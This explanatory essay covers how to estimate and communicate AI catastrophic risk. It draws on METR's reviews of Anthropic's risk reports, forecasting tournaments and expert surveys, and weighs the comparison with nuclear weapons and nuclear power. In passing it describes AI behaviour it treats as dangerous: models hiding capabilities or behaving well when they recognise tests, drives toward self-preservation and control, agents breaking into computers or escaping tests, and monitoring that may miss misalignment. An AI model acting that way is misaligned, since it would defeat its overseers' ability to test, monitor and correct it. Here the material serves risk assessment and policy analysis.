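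Many companies also assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But companies can miss a large total increase in risk if the baseline moves with each release. If each of five successive models adds 20 percent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks modest, but the fifth model is about two and a half times as risky as the original baseline (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the fable of the boiling frog, which doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

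The biggest weakness in estimates of residual risk is the lack of experience with safeguards. A refinery can look up how often its type of relief valve sticks, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in real use. Small changes in the wording of a request can also alter test results, and evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or poorer tools than its eventual users will have, which makes it look less capable than it is.

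Some of these gaps need new science, but others exist because companies have not done what other industries already do. Ziosi and colleagues put planning for foreseeable misuse in the second group. In their view, experts have not reached a consensus on how reliable AI safeguards are. Their review proposes no solutions and leaves out communication to keep its scope manageable, so anyone who wants risk specialists to lead public communication will need another source on how they should do it.

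### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models provide a practical test of these methods. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. The misalignment section supports its conclusions with eight claims, much as a safety case would. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have kept hidden, and another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have escaped notice.

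Four arguments support the claim about unnoticed misalignment, and each on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail for the same reason. Two fire alarms that each miss one fire in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but a single power cut could silence both. Similarly, a model that recognised tests could behave well in several of Anthropic's checks at once. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

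METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

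This is like an inspector passing a furnace because it is too small to burn the building down, without being sure the shut-off valve works. The owner could reasonably keep using that furnace but could not rely on the inspection to justify installing a bigger one.

AI companies keep releasing more capable models, and the limits of those models are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

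METR has questioned Anthropic's reasoning in other areas too. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Experts can thus agree about the level of danger while disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold.

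The reviewers' access and independence also matter. For the October review, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many supposedly external audits have been less than independent, partly because developers could block unwelcome findings.

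Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would now have access similar to an employee's. This greater access made METR's work harder for outsiders to check. METR's review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed five days later. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

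### Speaking without a credible probability

A public speaker can say a good deal about AI risk without giving a probability, by describing what might go wrong step by step, which of those steps researchers have already seen in tests, and which safeguards have no record in real use. The speaker can also cite survey results if they are presented as opinion. For example, the speaker can accurately say that the median AI scientist in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 percent, but nobody knows whether the chance is actually 5 percent.

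Words such as "low" and "very unlikely" need just as much care. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk went from "very low" to "low". The two reports define the risk somewhat differently, and a reader can't tell from the words alone whether it doubled, grew tenfold or stayed the same. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ties such phrases to numbers and uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 percent, but many listeners would take it to mean they can stop worrying.

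A speaker can also compare the evidence that advanced AI is safe with the evidence other industries must provide. A careful speaker can defend the claim that "nobody has shown that this risk is as low as we require of a refinery." A critic may answer that nobody has shown the risk to be high, which is also true. Which point matters more depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Price's "big bang, low bar" principle implies.

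Policymakers don't have to settle on a probability before making a decision, either. Planners who deal with climate change and natural disasters often test a policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Someone could similarly argue that better monitoring of AI agents would be worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000, because it would also catch ordinary break-ins like those in Anthropic's tests. The same argument would not justify a worldwide ban, because a ban would be so costly that the case for it depends much more on how likely the catastrophe is.

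An honest public statement about the Anthropic models of July 2026 would include two judgments from outside reviewers. The reviewers thought the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a greater danger.

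## Whose judgments about AI have proved more accurate

Many AI scientists and generalist forecasters have made predictions about AI that anyone can now check. The AI scientists predicted the pace of progress more accurately, though both groups expected it to be slower than it was. No group has yet shown that it can predict how much harm AI will cause.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know the research on its dangers. Field (2025) reports a survey of 111 people, about a tenth of those invited, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

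Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea behind Hinton's warning about subgoals. It means that AI systems with very different goals, such as designing drugs and trading shares, would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, like getting more computing power and staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it.

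Some of them may have known the idea by another name. About half of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it. Quoting only the 77 percent figure makes the field sound more alarmed than it is.

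### Whether reading makes experts worry

Respondents who knew the safety terms were less likely to dismiss the danger. One term was *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

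But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more firmly than the academics did. Even a small group like this can produce a correlation across a whole sample. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

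Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If reading the arguments makes people worry, the first three groups should have become more concerned than the fourth. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

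That is some evidence that a little more information would not persuade sceptics, but it is weak. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text. Years of study might have a larger effect.

Sceptics could also cite Field's data. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning concepts, which could suggest that fear comes from not understanding the technology. The survey can't rule out either explanation.

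### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, reports that its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared 89 experts on various threats to humanity with 80 *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead. From June to October 2022, participants explained their estimates and could earn money by persuading others.

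The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported in 2023 that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. All these estimates come from a tournament that ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

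Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think people look for support for their existing beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Consistent with this explanation, those most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

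The experts were not a cross-section of their fields either. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the institute got estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower when it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among people used to thinking about probabilities, but the institute had not tested this on the tournament's participants.

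### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of those questions were about AI progress, which was faster than either group had expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
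|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but on average even they thought these results about three times as likely not to happen as to happen.

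Experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Four questions about AI can't show whether the experts understood something the superforecasters had missed or were just more optimistic about technology.

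Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason for public speakers to quote a large group's median rather than one famous scientist's number.

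### Eighteen months of faster progress

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. The writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, later checked his own and other people's predictions against the next 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

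AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem that its AI agents had found. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most people's, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

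Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024, unsure whether the faster one would last. That was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued.

His scoring is less formal than the tournament's. He chose which predictions to revisit, and the conclusion that AI is moving fast supports what he had already argued, although he counts himself among those who were wrong. Still, by his reckoning, what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months, which counts against dismissing their claims as advertising. An audience has some reason to believe these leaders about what the next models will be able to do, even if it distrusts their views on regulation.

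### The Delphi panel

The 2026 Delphi study by the research group MIT FutureTech asked directly about harm, unlike Todd's comparison. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. People could also nominate themselves through a public form. Only nine of the 272 participants said they worked for a company building the most advanced AI. Participants assessed only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk.

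Noetel reports their estimates for the five years to late 2030 in two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments take no further AI-specific precautions. In the second, they take practical, cost-effective ones. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks in the first scenario and for five in the second. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 percent in the first scenario and 12 percent in the second. For reckless competition between developers, it fell from about 17 to 7 percent.

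A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The 2022 tournament used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be added together either. If each risk had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but 10 percent if they always occurred together. The panel did not estimate the combined chance.

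Noetel calls the participants AI risk specialists, which here means people who work on AI's possible harms, whether or not they trained as safety engineers or risk managers. Noetel acknowledges that they are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

Some of that caution was lost when the findings reached a wider audience. The paper explains that its percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real events. But a headline in the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The sentence below it includes the words "experts judged", but people who read only the headline will mistake expert opinion for a measured probability.

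### Which experts, and compared with whom

AI experts appear more worried about AI than superforecasters but less worried than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to 100, experts on average rated risk at 19 and benefit at 15, while the public rated risk at 35 and benefit at −5.

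The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or that people would lose control of it. The experts thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health, but also that it would favour some groups over others. In judging AI overall, the experts gave perceived benefits about three times as much weight as perceived risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. This difference partly reflects values, so better information would not necessarily remove it.

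The experts in this study seem much calmer than the Delphi panel, probably in large part because of how the researchers found them. Brauner and colleagues recruited AI academics through their own networks and from recent publications, whereas the Delphi study required its panelists to have experience with AI's risks. The choice of experts can largely determine the answer, so a speaker who says that "experts believe" something should say which experts.

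None of these studies scored safety engineers, reliability engineers or risk managers as a separate group. Superforecasters are good at predicting in general, but few of them have been responsible for preventing accidents at a hazardous site such as a refinery. Their record on AI progress is therefore not evidence for or against the judgment of risk specialists.

### From capabilities to harm

AI experts' better record on progress might seem to make their higher estimates of extinction more credible. A simple calculation shows why it helps only a little. The chance that a certain kind of AI causes extinction is

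chance that someone builds it × chance that it causes extinction if built.

Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38 percent by putting the first chance at 50 percent and the second at 0.76 percent. If the events of 2026 persuaded this person that someone is certain to build such an AI, the estimate would double to 0.76 percent, still only about a quarter of the AI experts' 3 percent. Most of the disagreement would be about the second number, and mathematics scores provide little evidence about that.

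The two numbers are partly linked. If AI improves faster than expected, governments and engineers have less time to prepare, which could raise the second number too. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about the pace therefore has good reason to reconsider both.

Short-term accuracy in the tournament also seems to be a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts are right. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well participants did on the 38 questions and how high they rated the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently lean towards either alarm or calm.

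Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right, even though they badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Capabilities can advance much faster than their economic effects because companies take time to change how they work. A model that can do a job does not immediately replace the people who have it. Harm also depends on circumstances, including who gets access to a model and how well its safeguards work. However, some harms could arrive much faster than economic change, since a cyberattack doesn't require companies to reorganise.

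### A record that would count

Predictions about extinction itself will never be much use for comparing forecasters. The AI experts' median forecast put the chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100 at 97 percent, and the superforecasters' put it at 99.6 percent. Survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03 (0.996 ÷ 0.97), too little to change a reasonable person's mind. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

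The Forecasting Research Institute later worked with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Searching for such questions is more useful than exchanging more percentages, because each side has to say in advance what would count against its view.

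A useful record would consist of many predictions about smaller harms and about safeguards. For instance, AI scientists, risk specialists and generalists could all predict how much money AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost next year, or how many AI agents will escape from a company's tests before its staff notice. Suppose one group gives each of 50 unrelated incidents a 10 percent chance and another gives each a 2 percent chance. The first group expects about five incidents and the second expects one, so the actual number would usually show which group was closer. Being closer would not prove that group right about extinction, but it would at least give the group a record of judging harm.

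AI itself may soon make many of these forecasts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Nobody yet knows how well that skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how much a law requiring outside tests would reduce incidents. Governments most need answers to conditional questions, and they would have an obvious reason to check an AI system's estimate of how dangerous AI is.

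The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, when the Delphi panel's five years also end. Coxon's warning was about the end of the same decade, so governments will have to make many of their decisions before those results are available.

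## The comparison with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

People who must act on a new danger before it has a track record tend to compare it to an older one. In debates about AI, they have very often chosen nuclear technology. But "nuclear" covers at least four comparisons, and each supports a different conclusion.

| AI compared with | Who has used the comparison | What listeners may conclude |
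|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk | AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war |
| Nuclear power plants | David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI | Companies should build in layers of protection before they run a powerful system |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency | Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman | Governments can inspect AI projects and stop dangerous ones from spreading |
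| The Manhattan Project | Dan Hendrycks | The people who built AI have a duty to warn about it, and others should listen |

Listeners can easily confuse the comparison with nuclear power and the comparison with nuclear weapons. When someone asks AI companies to copy the safeguards of a power station, for example, some people will think the speaker is comparing AI to a bomb.

### Weapons and the scale of destruction

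The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war as a priority. Musk went further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sceptics also use the comparison. Yann LeCun thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

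Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear technology could both cause a catastrophe, have both peaceful and violent uses, and emerged during a rivalry between great powers. But the evidence for the danger is very different. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does, and physicists can calculate the blast from a given bomb. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and experts disagree about whether and how it could. A speaker who puts AI on a par with nuclear war therefore implies a certainty about the danger that AI scientists don't have.

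Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to picturing AI risk as sudden destruction. In an essay published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) and by CISAC at Stanford, they argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, starving people thousands of miles from any explosion. The damage would spread through the weather, farming and trade, and every step is uncertain. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI is already disrupting societies in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation spreads distrust and fake images and videos weaken democratic debate. They also warn that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race more dangerous.

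Their comparison with nuclear winter is useful as a warning not to wait for an explosion. But nuclear winter could kill more people than the bombs, so anyone who finds "more like nuclear winter" reassuring has misunderstood it. The comparison is also of little use for sudden harms. Their 2024 examples came from social media and politics, whereas in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If agents shut down an electricity grid, the damage would start at once.

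The weapons comparison also blurs the difference between accident and deliberate use. Nuclear weapons do the most damage when a government decides to launch them, even if a false alarm leads to the decision. Someone could deliberately misuse AI too, for instance to make a pathogen. But in the catastrophe that Hinton describes, nobody has to choose to attack anyone. A company loses control of a system that it wanted to work properly. A nuclear power plant is a closer match for that danger, because its operators don't want an accident either.

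The distinction matters for policy because deterrence works only on those who can be made to fear retaliation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack the infrastructure it needed. That might stop a government from starting such a project, but it would not restrain a system that had already escaped.

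### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly diverting material into weapons. Asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb, Hassabis called for an international institution for AI and cited the IAEA as a guide. Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have made similar suggestions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of the most advanced AI. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips, under an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

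Any plan to control AI the way nuclear weapons are controlled depends on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero call the dependence on physical inputs a "fortunate similarity" for anyone who hopes to control AI.

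Chips are harder to detect than uranium, however, because they are not radioactive. Intelligence agencies can also notice a country acquiring reactors and centrifuges, but smugglers have reportedly moved large quantities of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, while no improvement in design will let a country build an atomic bomb without any plutonium or enriched uranium.

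Controlling AI becomes much harder once a company has trained a model, because the model is a computer file that, unlike a warhead, can be sent over the internet. If a developer releases it openly, anyone can copy it. Users can also cheaply remove many safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means giving it a little extra training on new examples. Controls on chips can therefore limit who trains the most powerful models but do little about a model already in circulation. Klyman and Piliero reach almost the same conclusion, so they are less opposed to chip controls than their summary, "more different than alike", might suggest.

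Inspectors would also struggle to decide what to forbid. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can look for a particular step, such as further enrichment, that a peaceful programme doesn't need. The United States has energy agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep their nuclear programmes peaceful. With general-purpose AI, there is no such step to look for, because the same model could help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

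AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the non-proliferation system is essentially an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. The article doesn't expect such control to last for AI, because rivals can eventually learn to make chips and knowledge can be copied without limit. It also argues that AI has no clear line to stop countries from crossing. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, but a crude AI model gives a country very little, and a better one gives it somewhat more.

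That is a good argument against treating today's AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but it may not apply to superintelligence. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would create a clear line, but sets this possibility aside as unproven. Many people who want an international agency are worried about that possibility. A treaty limited to the few projects that might produce superintelligence would avoid much of the criticism, although governments would still need to agree on which projects those were.

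The two technologies also differ in who owns them. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could bargain over what they owned. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may have changed by the time diplomats finish negotiating. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, finds that the two resemble each other in their consequences but differ mainly in how fast they spread, and doubts that traditional treaties can keep up. Private ownership does give regulators one advantage, because a government can fine or close a company on its own territory but can't do that to a rival state.

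Defenders of the comparison answer that arms control once looked impossible too. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* argues that rival governments could not agree on nuclear limits until engineers had built the technology to check them, so people should now build the equivalent for AI. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker's study of where nuclear verification succeeded and failed. Baker concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be manageable if governments concentrated on chips and began preparing early. Fujimoto and Benz are more cautious about checking the models themselves, because the methods for working out what happens inside them don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

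Verification would not be enough if a rival thought the treaty unfair. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily see a chip agreement led by the United States and its allies the same way. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. But waiting for mutual vulnerability could mean acting too late. In 1965, when asked about talks with the Soviet Union to halt the spread of nuclear weapons, Oppenheimer said it was "twenty years too late", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

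Even Klyman and Piliero want to keep one nuclear precedent, the sharing of safety technology between enemies. They describe how the United States shared permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other had them. An AI equivalent would be valuable but might be difficult to share. Another study in Hatz's review found that countries need more trust to share complicated safety technology, because explaining it can reveal secrets about the system it protects.

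### Running an AI company like a nuclear plant

In early October 2026, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and argued that this approach was no longer good enough for such capable systems. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and carefully and use several layers of protection, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

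Robinson thought AI companies needed outside help to work this out. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). This is unusually direct support for risk specialists from a former employee of a leading AI company. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

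News coverage changed his point slightly. Chen's (2026) Engadget headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, is about regulation, while the passages that Constantin and AFP quoted are about how companies operate. A company can add layers of protection by itself, but nuclear regulation also requires a law and inspectors with the power to shut a plant down. Some people would accept the extra layers but reject the inspectors, including the AI executives who had met at the White House that week and committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules.

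Of the four comparisons, this one transfers best to AI, because independent review, backup systems and clear responsibility aren't specific to nuclear technology. The difficulty is knowing what to certify. Nuclear engineers can define the safe operation of a reactor, but Robinson complained that the AI industry had not even defined alignment.

The nuclear industry wasn't always careful, either. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence, notes that "some safety corners were cut". When people hold up nuclear power as a model for AI, they mean the industry that emerged after decades of experience and several serious accidents. AI companies could apply what that industry learned without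 repeating its accidents, but only to dangers that resemble those it has already faced.

### Self-regulation in the nuclear industry

Bhardwaj thinks AI companies can start regulating themselves before governments act. He describes them as "hostages of one another", because one reckless company pressures the rest to follow, and a serious accident at any company could discredit them all. The nuclear industry had a similar problem and, in his view, managed to regulate itself.

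In the United States, the main body for this is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Electricity companies founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, because they realised that another accident could ruin them all. INPO monitors operating data, visits plants and shares lessons between them. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

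Members had financial reasons to put up with this. According to INPO, recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and MIT researchers who modelled INPO's effects in 1998 found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. As Reddy explains in an essay on AI insurance, the Price-Anderson Act also required nuclear operators to buy as much private insurance as they could and to share further costs after a major accident. If those further costs came to $5 billion and 50 operators split them equally, each would owe $100 million no matter whose reactor had failed. Each operator would therefore want to know how the worst-run plant was doing.

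Self-regulation therefore worked alongside a compulsory regulator, shared liability and insurers who wanted to avoid paying out. AI companies face much less of this pressure. Most of the leading ones belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk, but Lawfare points out that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), who also studied nuclear power and aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, think such bodies can still be useful because the companies have so much of the expertise. Bhardwaj himself calls government regulation "essential". His argument is a good reason to start an AI version of INPO now, but the nuclear record doesn't show that such a body would work without an equivalent of the NRC.

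The nuclear model is also under strain. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs had founded many of the new nuclear companies, and one adviser said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that AI companies' demand for electricity is undermining nuclear regulation. An AI company that promises to be as careful as a nuclear plant should therefore specify which plant and which decade's rules it means.

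Nuclear power is a much poorer model for talking to the public. Gruber (2026) quotes an essay on how the industry spent two decades talking over people and had little public trust when accidents happened. Alvin Weinberg, one of its pioneers, admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly". After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, utilities cancelled more than a hundred planned American reactors, though high costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. Nuclear engineers were among the world's best-trained risk specialists, but that did not make them good at explaining risk to the people who lived with it. Robinson may be right that such specialists know how to make AI companies safer, but it doesn't follow that they should explain AI to the public.

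### The atomic scientists' example

In November 1945, scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded an organisation that later became the Federation of American Scientists. They believed that people with technical training had an ethical duty to see that society used their work responsibly. The organisation now also draws lessons from the nuclear age for AI, as in its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Hendrycks was appealing to this tradition when he compared the signatories of the 2023 statement to atomic scientists.

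The comparison with nuclear weapons holds in one respect. Some physicists saw the danger years before the public could have known about it, much as AI company employees now see new capabilities first. Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission research secret, and he alerted the US government to the danger. A study reviewed by Hatz found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

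The atomic scientists, however, worked in secret for a government at war, while many AI scientists work for companies that want customers and investors. Physicists could also agree on roughly what a working bomb would do, but Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

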